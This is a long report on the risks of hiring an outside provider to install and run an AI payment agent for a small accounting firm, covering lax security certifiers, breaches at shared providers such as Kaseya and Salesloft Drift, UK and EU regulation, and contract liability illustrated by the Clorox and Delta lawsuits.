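Websites that take card payments usually need regular security scans from an outside company that the website chooses. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws to see what these companies would miss. A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the industry's rules required the shop to fix 26 of those. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, fixed only what each company required, and repeated the scan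 until the shop passed.

| Scanner | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (shared technology) | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 (not approved) | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 (not approved) | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six companies passed the shop despite serious flaws. The payment industry's security council, which requires scanning companies to pass a test, had approved four of them. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the $250 scanner left fewer flaws than the $2,995 one.

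Some of these failures had little to do with conflicts of interest. Scanners struggled to find flaws in the shop's own code, and four general website scanners mostly missed them too. Passing the shop after finding a flaw is harder to excuse. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, but only two required the shop to close it. Commercial pressure is one plausible reason, though the study did not test for it.

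Rahaman and colleagues also ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real shopping and payment sites and found at least one flaw that should have prevented certification on 86% of them. They assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require it. The 86% figure also depends heavily on one flaw, a missing check on outside scripts, which affected 63% of the sites. But about 43% had two or more disqualifying flaws, so the problem was probably widespread even if 86% is too high.

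### The allegations against Delve

Advice and auditing are not always independent, even when separate companies provide them. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits such as SOC 2, in which an accounting firm reports on how a company protects its customers' data. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve of faking compliance (DeepDelver, *Delve - Fake Compliance as a Service*, 2026). According to The American Bazaar, the group alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and had written audit conclusions that the audit firms merely approved.

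Delve denied this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company as an automation platform that does not issue audit reports. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the posts a mix of "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve attributed similarities between reports to standard templates. The article also named three customers that were moving to rivals.

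By early April Delve had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it. Delve said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network, and Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by UDLAP, a Mexican university. Delve also offered customers free re-audits and said it would stay in business, according to Infinity Compliance. The central allegations were still in dispute in these April accounts. The accusers are anonymous, and Delve's concessions fall well short of an admission of fraud.

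The most serious allegation against Delve is that it wrote auditors' conclusions. If it did, another firm's signature would add very little, and Delve's point that it doesn't issue reports would not answer the allegation. Even if Delve is right about every disputed fact, auditors who rely on a software company for introductions to clients have a reason to keep it happy. A deployment provider that sent all its clients to one certifier could create the same incentive. A client should ask who recommended the certifier, how much of the certifier's work comes from the provider, and how many of the provider's agents the certifier has failed.

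### What safeguards would cost in a small market

These cases support five safeguards: assigning auditors centrally, paying them a flat fee, rechecking their work, testing them with deliberately flawed systems, and publishing failures. Their cost would vary with the number of certificates. The table gives hypothetical extra costs per certificate for two schemes, assuming that companies now pay £3,000 for an audit that costs £5,000 to do well and that each recheck costs £2,500.

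| Safeguard | 200 certificates a year, five auditors | 20 certificates a year, two auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Assign auditors at random and collect fees centrally | £50 | £500 |
| Pay a flat fee that covers the work | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Recheck eight agents per auditor | £500 | £2,000 |
| Give each auditor a flawed test agent | £200 | £1,250 |
| Publish withdrawals and failure rates | £20 | £200 |

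The flat fee is the largest cost in the bigger scheme, but it only replaces a fee that was too low to pay for a thorough audit. Gujarat's central fund similarly paid nearly twice the usual price for audits. Whoever runs the fund should earn the same whether applicants pass or fail, so a scheme owner that depends on selling more certificates should not run it.

Under random assignment, auditors would sometimes have to learn an unfamiliar system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where this takes a lot of work. For example, an auditor could keep the same client for three years, as long as the client couldn't dismiss the auditor. If a market has only two auditors, a past advisory job could easily disqualify one of them, so a small scheme might have to bring in auditors from abroad.

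A small scheme is at the greatest disadvantage in rechecks. If an auditor wrongly passed 29% of agents, matching the rate of false readings in Gujarat, eight random rechecks would have a 94% chance of finding at least one mistake. A 20% recheck rate would provide eight rechecks per auditor in the larger scheme but only two in the smaller one, where the chance would be about 50%. To get eight per auditor, the smaller scheme would have to recheck 16 of its 20 agents.

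A scheme with two auditors would get better value from a flawed test agent. It could build one with perhaps 30 known faults for £15,000 and submit it to both auditors under the name of an invented company. At £5,000 per audit, the exercise would cost £25,000, compared with £40,000 for the 16 rechecks. It would also show which kinds of fault each auditor misses. The scheme would need to alter the agent every year so that auditors didn't recognise it.

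Publishing failures takes little effort, but figures from a small market can mislead. If one in five applicants deserves to fail, there is still an 11% chance that all ten of an honest auditor's clients deserve to pass. Failure rates should therefore cover several years. The scheme should publish the details of a fault only after the client has repaired it, to avoid helping attackers.

All five safeguards would add nearly £6,000 to the cost of each certificate in the smaller scheme, or about £4,000 without the rechecks. Few vendors would pay that voluntarily if a more lenient certifier offered a similar-looking certificate for £3,000, so large buyers or insurers would have to insist on the stricter one.

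The accounting firm can get some of this protection without a scheme by choosing and paying the tester itself. It should find the tester without the provider's help, because a tester who relies on the provider's recommendations may favor the provider to keep getting them. It should also agree a fixed fee in advance, payable whether or not the agent passes.

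## The provider's own access as a security risk

Even a careful, independent test of the accounting firm's agent could overlook the risk posed by the firm's provider. A provider that stays on to install updates needs access to the firm's systems, and someone who breaks into the provider may be able to use that access. Card payment installers created the same danger when they used one password for all their customers.

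### What a provider may keep after set-up

A provider that runs an agent for a client has a legitimate use for most of the following.

| What the provider may hold | Why it is useful | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator account on the agent's machine | Repairing faults | Change the agent's instructions and tools |
| Control of the service that issues tokens | Adjusting the agent's access | Issue new tokens whenever the old ones expire |
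| The right to send updates | Installing security fixes | Put hostile software on every client's machine |
| Administrator role at the bank | Setting payment limits | Raise the limits |
| Copies of logs | Investigating errors | Read invoices and suppliers' bank details |
| The handover file | Answering the client's questions | Learn where the client is weakest |

Several of the accounting firm's protections would fail against an intruder with this access. Tokens that expire after 15 minutes are little help if the intruder can issue more. The bank enforces the £2,000 limit on draft payments, but an administrator could raise it to £200,000. A partner should therefore hold the administrator role and make any change personally, with the provider only advising. The handover file is easy to forget because it isn't a password, but it lists every system the agent can reach and every unrepaired risk.

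A provider with 200 clients will probably manage them from one console and keep their credentials in one store, because logging in to each client separately would take up much of the working day. An intruder who broke into the console or the store could therefore gain access to all 200 clients.

### The Kaseya attack

Many managed service providers use remote-management software to look after clients' computers from one place. CISA's *Kaseya Ransomware Attack* (2021) describes how criminals used a flaw in one such product, Kaseya's VSA, to attack service providers and their clients with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

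The attack began on 2 July 2021. Three days later, Kaseya (2021) said that attackers had breached about 50 of its more than 35,000 direct customers. Many of its direct customers are service providers for businesses with fewer than 30 staff, such as dental practices and small accounting offices. Kaseya estimated that the attack had compromised 800 to 1,500 of these businesses, or 16 to 30 for each direct customer breached.

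Kaseya stressed that its customers managed at least 800,000 small businesses, so the attack had reached fewer than 0.2% of them. The company had an interest in reporting a low figure, and experts told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that it was too early to know how many businesses were affected, because the attack came just before a holiday weekend. Even so, most of the 800 Coop supermarkets in Sweden closed because their cash registers stopped working, and more than 100 kindergartens in New Zealand reportedly went offline.

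Some customers lost the service without being attacked. Kaseya shut down the cloud version of VSA as a precaution, although it had no evidence of a breach there, and did not begin restoring it until 11 July. Providers that relied on the cloud version had to look after their clients some other way for nine days.

### The tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, owned by the software company Salesloft. It connects to customers' other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Drift held an access token for each connection. According to The Hacker News (2025), an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025. Salesloft told CyberScoop that the intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

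According to Google's account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the intruder used the tokens between 8 and 18 August to copy large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce records, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also used tokens for Drift's email connection, and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen.

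One of Google's analysts told CyberScoop that the theft had potentially affected more than 700 organisations, but by early September only 22 companies had publicly confirmed that they were affected. The real number of victims is probably between the two, since some of the 700 may have lost nothing and others may have kept quiet. Elastic (2025), a software company that used Drift, found that the theft had exposed one email account and none of its Salesforce data.

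A company with excellent security could still have lost data, because Salesforce would have treated anyone using the stolen token as Drift. Narrow permissions did limit which email accounts the intruder could reach to those that customers had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company.

### AI suppliers in 2026

Context AI offered an office suite whose agents could act in a user's other applications. In March 2026 the company found an intruder in its cloud systems, informed one customer and shut down the product. According to Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), the company learned only on 19 April, partly from the hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' access tokens.

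Vercel was not a Context AI customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up for the suite with a work account and chosen "Allow All" when prompted for permissions. Vercel's settings apparently let the employee grant them. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's account, moved into Vercel's internal systems and read settings that some of Vercel's own customers had stored there, which could include passwords and keys. Some of those customers may never have heard of Context AI. Vercel does not say how many customers it notified, but it says Context AI's application had hundreds of users across many organisations.

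A similar theft happened on 11 June at Klue, a software company whose product connects to customers' Salesforce accounts. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) says that an intruder collected customers' access tokens, and that Klue replaced the credentials the next morning after a warning from Salesforce. It doesn't say how many victims there were. Klue and Context AI both needed information from another company to discover what had happened to their customers' tokens, so a provider won't necessarily be the first to notice a break-in.

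### How one failure reaches many clients

Suppose 200 clients each run their own agent, and each has an independent 2% chance of a break-in every year. Together they should expect four break-ins a year (200 × 0.02). Now suppose all 200 use one provider, which has a 2% chance of a break-in each year, and an intruder there can reach every client. The average is still four client break-ins a year, but most years would have none and about one year in 50 would have 200.

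| | 200 independent clients | 200 clients behind one provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average break-ins a year | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of a year with none | 1.8% | 98% |
| Chance of one to eight in a year | 96% | 0% |
| Chance of 200 in a year | Practically zero | 2% |

Each client faces the same 2% risk whether break-ins hit clients separately or all at once, but a break-in that hits everyone is harder to recover from. The provider can send engineers to four clients at the same time, but if 200 need help, most will have to wait. If each client lost £20,000, a provider with £1 million of insurance could cover the £80,000 lost by four clients, but only a quarter of the £4 million lost by 200. Insurers worry about simultaneous claims for the same reason.

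The comparison also treats the provider's risk as replacing the client's own, but in practice the two add up. If each is 2%, the client faces a total risk of almost 4%. Hiring the provider still makes sense if its work lowers the client's own risk by more than its access adds. For example, if careful configuration cut the client's own risk from 2% to 0.5% and the provider's access added 1%, the total would be about 1.5%.

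The Kaseya and Drift figures suggest that break-ins rarely reach every client, and a provider can make it even less likely that one will. It could divide its 200 clients into ten groups, each with separate credentials and administrator accounts. If an intruder could then reach only one group, the worst year would have 20 victims and the average would fall to 0.4 a year. Its engineers would have to switch between accounts all day, so a client should ask whether they actually do.

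### Limits that a client can set

The accounting firm can also limit the provider's access from its own side. It could manage most of these measures without a security team.

| Limit | Cost in convenience | Practical for a 40-person firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials the client controls | Someone must add and remove engineers' accounts | Yes |
| Access opened for each task | Repairs wait until someone opens it | Yes, if two people know how |
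| A separate environment | A hosting bill and more expensive support | Yes, if the provider builds it |
| Signed changes | Urgent fixes wait for a second signature | Only with outside help |
| Logs the provider cannot alter | Someone must read a summary | Yes, in a basic form |
| A tested way to leave | About a day a year | Yes |

The firm should start with the credentials, because several of the other limits depend on them. It should own the accounts with the hosting company and the model developer, and give each of the provider's engineers a named login that the finance manager can disable. It should also change the setting that let Vercel's employee connect an outside application, so that only the finance manager can approve new connections. This change takes a few minutes and slightly inconveniences staff.

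The engineers' logins can stay disabled until there is work to do. The provider installs tested security fixes within three days, so two two-hour windows a week would usually be enough, and the logins would work for about 208 hours a year, or 2.4% of the time. An intruder could wait for a window, as the one in Salesloft's account might well have done, so the finance manager should also check what the provider did each time. In an emergency at night, someone would have to open access, or the clerk would have to enter invoices by hand in the morning.

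The benefit of a separate environment is less clear. Context AI says the theft did not affect business clients who ran its agents in their own environments. In the Kaseya attack, however, the criminals hit copies of VSA that customers ran themselves, while Kaseya found no evidence of a breach in its cloud service. Putting each client's agent on a separate machine achieves little if one tool has administrator rights on all the machines. The accounting firm should ask what tool the provider uses to manage its clients, and whether someone who controlled it could reach them all.

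If changes must be signed, the agent's machine rejects any update that lacks an approved signature. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* demonstrates a related mechanism for protecting a developer's model on a customer's computers. In a small test, the system released the model's key to the approved software but withheld it when the software had been changed. Approval must also be renewed regularly, and the software must stop serving the model if approval lapses. The specification is still at an early stage, and the test used simulated evidence and a dummy key.

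The same idea could protect a client from its provider, but an intruder who controls the provider's signing key can sign hostile updates. To prevent this, a second person would need to hold another key, but a partner at an accounting firm can't judge whether an update is safe. The firm could pay an outside specialist to approve updates, or accept the provider's signature alone and rely more on the payment limits that only a partner can change.

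The firm can use the logs of systems it already pays for. The bank, the ledger and the email service each keep a record that the provider can't edit unless it has an administrator role there. The intruder in the Drift case deleted some traces of the searches, but Salesforce's logs survived, so customers could still find out what the intruder had taken. A weekly email listing the provider's logins would let the finance manager spot an unusual one, such as a login made on a Sunday night. The provider should also delete its own copies of the logs when it no longer needs them, so that an intruder can't steal the invoices they contain.

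### Practising the exit

A client may need to leave its provider because the price has risen, the provider has gone out of business, or someone has broken into the provider's systems. In an emergency the client may have only hours to act, so it should know the steps in advance. It needs a current list of the provider's accounts and tokens, its own copy of the configuration and tests, and a contract clause that requires the provider to help for a month or so after notice.

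Deleting an account, like removing OpenClaw, does not cancel stolen keys, so Vercel told its customers to replace the keys first. The accounting firm would likewise disable the provider's logins, then replace every credential the provider could have seen, before closing accounts and asking the provider to confirm in writing that it has deleted the firm's data.

Once a year, the firm could disable all the provider's access for a day and see whether the agent still works. If the agent stops because its tokens come from a service on the provider's own computers, the firm has learned that cutting off the provider during an attack would also stop the agent. The firm could also pay another specialist for half a day to install a security fix using only the handover file. If the specialist can't do it, the firm does not yet have a practical way to leave the provider.

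### NIS2 and the UK bill

Regulators are starting to treat providers with this kind of access as a risk in their own right. The EU's NIS2 directive requires managed service providers to manage security risks and report significant incidents. It generally applies to providers with at least 50 staff, or with turnover and a balance sheet total both above €10 million. Its definition of a managed service provider includes installation as well as maintenance, so the directive could cover a firm of that size that installs agents without running them.

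Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and some are very late. Ireland's government approved its bill for publication only around the start of December 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026). NIS2 also requires the organisations it covers to consider the security of their direct suppliers, so a hospital might demand safeguards from a small provider that the directive exempts.

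The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate managed service providers for the first time. It is close to becoming law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). After the bill becomes law, providers' duties will start only once the government has made further regulations.

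The bill covers medium and large providers, including foreign ones that serve UK clients. A provider is exempt if it has fewer than 50 employees and a turnover of €10 million or less (Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). An MP told the committee examining the bill that about 11,000 managed service providers were active in the UK in 2023, and that only 1,500 to 1,700 of them were medium or large (Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026)). Around 85% would therefore be exempt, probably including the kind of specialist that a 40-person accounting firm can afford. The government could still designate a small provider as a critical supplier.

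Headcount is a poor measure of this risk. A provider with eight staff could hold administrator access to 200 accounting firms, and it could serve many more as agents take over more of the routine work. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged in the same debate that size is not a "complete or perfect proxy" for risk. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that a House of Lords committee has since urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber security regulation.

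The bill's definition also excludes companies that install a system but do not manage it afterwards, according to the UK government's *Relevant managed service providers* (2025). If such a company installed an agent and forgot to close its own login, the rules would not cover it, although the login would be as useful to an attacker as a regulated provider's.

To limit shared failure, some MPs proposed capping how many customers in one sector a provider may serve if its failure could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. The opposition spokesman replied that a cap could restrict customers' choice and make scarce expertise harder to hire. A cap also might not prevent shared failure. The criminals behind the Kaseya attack reached clients of many providers through software those providers shared, so spreading clients across more providers would have helped only if some of those providers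 had used different software.

For clients, the most useful part of the bill may be the duty to warn them. A regulated provider would have to notify the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. After that report, it would have to identify and tell the customers likely to have been harmed. A client might therefore hear nothing for three days, and a thief with an administrator's login could do a lot of harm in that time. The accounting firm can ask for a phone call within 24 hours, even if the provider doesn't yet know what happened, and disable the provider's logins during the investigation. Because a fraudster could make the same call, the finance manager should ring back on a number already on file before changing any passwords.

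## Liability between the client and the provider

Suppose the accounting firm moves to a new office, and Harris Builders sends it an invoice for £180,000. The agent is only allowed to draft payments of up to £2,000 each, so the provider advises a partner to raise the bank's limits to £200,000. The finance manager forwards the invoice to the agent with the note "Harris, please pay today." The agent drafts a payment to Harris Stationery, another supplier on the firm's list, and two partners release it without opening the invoice. Harris Stationery becomes insolvent before returning the money, and the firm still owes Harris Builders £180,000.

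A client's claim against the provider for a loss depends mainly on the contract between them, although injured outsiders can rely on other rules.

### What the firm must prove

The firm could argue that the provider broke a specific promise in the contract or failed to take reasonable care. Under English law, a business that sells a service must carry it out with reasonable care and skill, even if the contract doesn't mention this. Either way, the firm must also show that the provider's failure caused the loss and that the contract doesn't exclude liability for that kind of loss.

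A claim that looks strong can fail if the provider's breach did not cause the loss. The provider had promised to run its full set of tests after widening any permission, and it skipped them. But if every supplier in those tests had a distinctive name, the agent would have passed, and the firm would have lost the money anyway.

The firm has a better argument about the advice. Its staff already prepared payments above £2,000 by hand, so a careful provider would have left the limits unchanged and suggested that the clerk pay the builder. The clerk could also have chosen the wrong Harris, but someone who had dealt with both companies probably wouldn't have.

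### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

Reasonable care means roughly what a competent provider would have done in the same position. The firm could cite the cyber agencies' guidance on least privilege, since the £200,000 limit was plainly inconsistent with it. The provider could reply that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management of AI. A judge may consider both the guidance and the certificate, but neither is conclusive.

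Even following the normal practice of an industry may not be enough. In 1932 an American appeals court considered two tugs that had lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a working radio would have warned the crews about the weather, and the court held the owner liable. One of the judges, Learned Hand, later proposed a test for such cases. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

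*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. English courts weigh similar considerations without using the formula.

A certificate can even help the client. To earn one, the provider may have written a procedure that requires new tests each time an agent gets wider permissions. An engineer who skips those tests has not done what the provider itself described as careful work. Guidance can also help either side. The agencies advise against using agents for sensitive tasks, so a provider that never mentioned this looks careless, while a client that went ahead after a written warning has a weaker claim.

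The firm can avoid much of this argument by requiring specific controls in the contract. It would then have to show only that the provider left one out, not that a competent provider would have included it. FMG Law, an American law firm, recommends using contracts and audits to manage expectations of suppliers, since no software product will ever be perfect.

### The clauses that decide most disputes

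Many disputes arise from how the contract describes the work. If it describes the work only as "install and maintain an AI agent", the provider can argue that setting payment limits was the firm's responsibility. The firm is better protected if the contract includes the permission table and makes the provider responsible for advising on any change to it.

Warranties often cover less than clients expect. CrowdStrike, a security company, typically warrants that its cloud services will meet general industry standards and match its online documentation. A similar warranty for the accounting firm's agent would cover how the software works but not whether £200,000 was a sensible limit. CrowdStrike also offers customers of one service a limited warranty that covers some of the costs of a security breach. This kind of warranty is more useful to a small client because it may not require proof that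 the provider was careless.

A liability cap limits how much one party must pay the other, and model developers set theirs low. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limits each side's liability, with some exceptions, to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to the copy published by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's business customers can likewise recover no more than a year's payments and must take disputes to arbitration instead of court, according to an automated summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Another ConductAtlas page shows that OpenAI's terms make exceptions for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities. If the accounting firm paid £50 a month for the model, a cap of one year's fees would let it recover only £600 of its £180,000 loss. A firm that bought the model through its provider might have no contract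 with the developer.

Contracts also exclude some losses, whatever the cap. Anthropic's clause excludes liability for lost profits, business, revenue, goodwill and data, among other things. If the provider's contract had the same clause, the firm could probably still claim the £180,000 as a direct loss. It would have more trouble recovering the income it lost if the unpaid builder stopped work and the new office opened late.

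An English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap on liability in a supplier's standard terms, even between two businesses. It considers, among other things, what the supplier could afford to pay and whether it could have bought insurance. The client would have to pay lawyers to find out whether a court would refuse to enforce the cap. *HR Software Loophole* (2026), an American legal article about employers and their software suppliers, proposes that American courts decline to enforce some caps on grounds of gross negligence or public policy.

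An indemnity is a promise to cover certain costs, usually those from an outsider's claim. CrowdStrike generally indemnifies customers against claims that its products infringe someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service Terms* indemnify enterprise customers against some claims over the use of a model's output. Neither indemnity would cover a payment to the wrong supplier. The firm could ask the provider to indemnify it for any payment the agent makes outside the permission table.

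A contract that includes a duty to update should state how quickly the provider must install security fixes and which changes need the client's permission. The provider may be in breach if it waits three months to install a fix, or if it installs an update the client had declined.

The contract should also require a record of who approved each permission. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* applies a similar rule to subcontractors. They may not move a customer's data out of the customer's own systems without written approval, and they must keep evidence of that approval and document their decisions about risks. At the accounting firm, the bank's records would show only that a partner raised the limit. The provider could use this in its defence, unless an email showed that the provider had recommended the change and given no warning.

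### How a cap changes the provider's incentives

The accounting firm pays its provider £24,000 a year to maintain the agent, and the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees. Even if the firm proves its entire claim, it recovers £24,000 of its £180,000 loss and bears the other £156,000.

The cap also weakens the provider's incentive to prevent losses. Suppose that for £3,000 a year the provider could add a program that compares the name on each invoice with the name on the payee's bank account, and that this would cut the annual risk of a £180,000 loss from 5% to 3%. The program would save an average of £3,600 a year (0.02 × £180,000), more than it costs, so under Hand's formula leaving it out would be negligent. But the provider would save only £480 a year (0.02 × £24,000), because the client bears the loss above the cap, so the provider has no financial reason to add the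 program.

The provider might still add the program to avoid losing the firm as a client. But if a serious loss would also cost the provider a year's fees from the firm, the program saves it only another £480.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, conclude from an economic model that an agent provider invests too little in safety because it gains only part of the value of reducing risk. Their model concerns harm to online platforms and outsiders, but a liability cap creates the same problem between a provider and its own client.

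A higher cap shifts more of the saving to the provider.

| Cap | Client's share of the loss | Control saves the provider | Control saves the client | Who would pay £3,000 for it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £24,000 | £156,000 | £480 | £3,120 | The client, just |
| £90,000 | £90,000 | £1,800 | £1,800 | Neither |
| £150,000 | £30,000 | £3,000 | £600 | The provider breaks even |
| £180,000 | £0 | £3,600 | £0 | The provider |

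The provider gains from adding the control only if the cap exceeds £150,000 (£3,000 ÷ 0.02), and the client gains from buying it only if the cap is below £30,000. Between those figures neither would pay for it alone, so a modest increase from a cap below £30,000 could leave the client without the control. They could still share the cost, but only if the client knew the control existed.

A higher cap also raises the provider's costs. At £24,000, the provider expects to pay out £1,200 a year (5% of £24,000). At £180,000 with the control in place, it would expect to pay out £5,400 and spend £3,000 on the control, so it would have to charge about £7,200 more to be no worse off. The client would avoid an average loss of £7,800 and come out £600 ahead. A 40-person firm should value the protection at more than £7,800, since losing £156,000 at once could threaten its survival. But a 30% higher fee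 is easy to see, and a client comparing quotes may choose the cheaper one.

These figures assume that the provider pays up to the cap after every loss. If the firm could prove its case only half the time, the control would be worth £1,800 to the provider even with a £180,000 cap. The firm would have to win about five cases in six for the provider to break even on it. As with a warranty, a higher cap also achieves little if the provider can't pay.

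The client can handle a single known control more simply by listing it in the contract, paying the £3,000 and checking that it works. A higher cap is more useful for precautions that the client doesn't know to ask for. The parties could also keep the low cap for ordinary mistakes and agree a higher one for specific failures, such as skipping a required test.

### Clorox v. Cognizant

No court appears to have ruled on a client's claim against a firm that configured its AI agent, so the closest cases concern other technology suppliers. In one, the American consumer goods company Clorox is suing Cognizant, which ran its IT service desk, including employee password resets, from 2013 to 2023.

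Clorox alleges that on 11 August 2023 a criminal phoned the service desk several times, pretended to be an employee and received new passwords without any real check. Staff were supposed to send callers to an online verification tool, according to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025). If the tool was unavailable, they had to ask for the caller's user name and the name of the caller's manager, and email both the employee and the manager after the reset. Clorox also says Cognizant repeatedly assured it that staff were following these steps.

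Cognizant disputed the scope of its work, replying that it did not manage Clorox's cyber security and had provided only limited help-desk services, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). Clorox says it had given the service desk a written procedure, so it may need to show only that staff ignored the procedure, not that Cognizant was responsible for security in general. Cognizant's reply could still affect the amount of any damages if better defences elsewhere in Clorox's network would have limited the harm.

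Clorox sued Cognizant for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation (TechRadar, *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*). By March 2026, a California judge had dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the $380 million lawsuit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The ruling did not establish that Clorox's account is true.

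Clorox has unusually direct evidence. Transcripts of the calls show service desk staff handing over passwords with little scrutiny, according to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* in Today's General Counsel. Without the transcripts, Clorox might have known only that someone had logged in with valid passwords.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its Falcon security software, which crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights as a result. It estimates its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million (Stempel, 2025, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*).

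Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error in its update by testing it on a single computer. Delta also says it had opted out of automatic updates, so CrowdStrike had no permission to install this one. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* notes that Delta took five days to restore its services, while American and United were nearly back to normal within three. Even if CrowdStrike was careless, this comparison could reduce the share of Delta's loss that it must pay.

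In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. A lawyer explained to Raconteur that gross negligence is much more serious than an ordinary mistake, and that proving it could allow Delta to escape the contract's liability cap. Stempel reports that the judge also let Delta pursue a narrower fraud claim about a promise not to create an "unauthorized back door", but some other outlets describe the fraud claim as dismissed.

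Judge Ellerbe was deciding only whether Delta's claims against CrowdStrike could continue. She assessed the allegations under what she called "indulgent standards", according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. She therefore made no finding that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent. She quoted CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, as saying that the company had done something "horribly wrong". He said this while accepting a "Most Epic Fail" award at a hacking conference, according to the complaint by Delta Air Lines (2024). Other suppliers may become less willing to explain their mistakes if such remarks can be quoted in court, so a client should require a written incident report in the contract.

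The judge was less sympathetic to Delta's attempt to avoid the economic loss rule. Under this rule, a company that has lost only money usually can't sue for negligence and has to rely on its contract. Ellerbe called Delta and CrowdStrike "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have agreed to avoid the rule, according to Transportation Today. A 40-person firm has less bargaining power than an airline, but it shouldn't expect a court to rewrite its contract. *HR Software Loophole* proposes exempting professional services from the rule, which could help clients whose providers give them advice.

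How much a client can recover depends heavily on the liability cap. CrowdStrike's lawyer told CRN that the contract limits damages to "single-digit-millions of dollars". If he is right, Delta would recover less than 2% of the $500 million it says it lost, compared with 13% for the accounting firm. Paul MacMahon, a law professor at the London School of Economics, also expected such a clause to severely limit what customers could recover, according to *CrowdStrike Faces Legal Battles After Major Outage*.

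The case has not produced a final decision. CrowdStrike said in its filing for the quarter ending 30 April 2026 that the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and that it had made small settlement offers to certain customers, which its insurance would cover entirely.

### Finding out what caused the payment

The payment to Harris Stationery had several causes, so each party can truthfully point to someone else's mistake. The model chose the wrong supplier, the finance manager's note was ambiguous, the provider had recommended a much higher limit, and two partners approved the draft without checking it.

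The firm needs records of what happened at each stage.

| Record | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| The email and note exactly as the agent received them | Was the instruction ambiguous? |
| The model version and the form it completed | Did the model pick the wrong supplier, or did other software change the number later? |
| The agent's instructions and settings that day | Had the provider told the agent to stop when two suppliers had similar names? |
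| The bank's history of limits, with the related emails | Who widened the permission, and on whose advice? |
| The approval page as the partners saw it, with times | Could they have spotted the mistake, and did they look? |

A specialist could then repeat the task in a test system and change one thing at a time. Suppose the agent picks Harris Stationery in 30 of 100 runs with the original note, but in only 2 of 100 when the note gives the builder's full name. It never picks the wrong one when it is also instructed to ask about similar names, and the bank refuses every draft under the old £2,000 limit. The finance manager's note made the mistake much more likely, but the provider could have prevented the loss by adding that instruction or keeping the old limit.

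These tests need the same model version that made the choice, and the developer may withdraw that version within months. The model's own explanation of its choice would be a poor substitute for the tests.

A provider that blames the model has a weak defence, since payment limits exist largely because models make mistakes, and a competent provider should expect those mistakes. The defence would be stronger if the developer had changed the model without warning and the provider had tested the earlier version properly.

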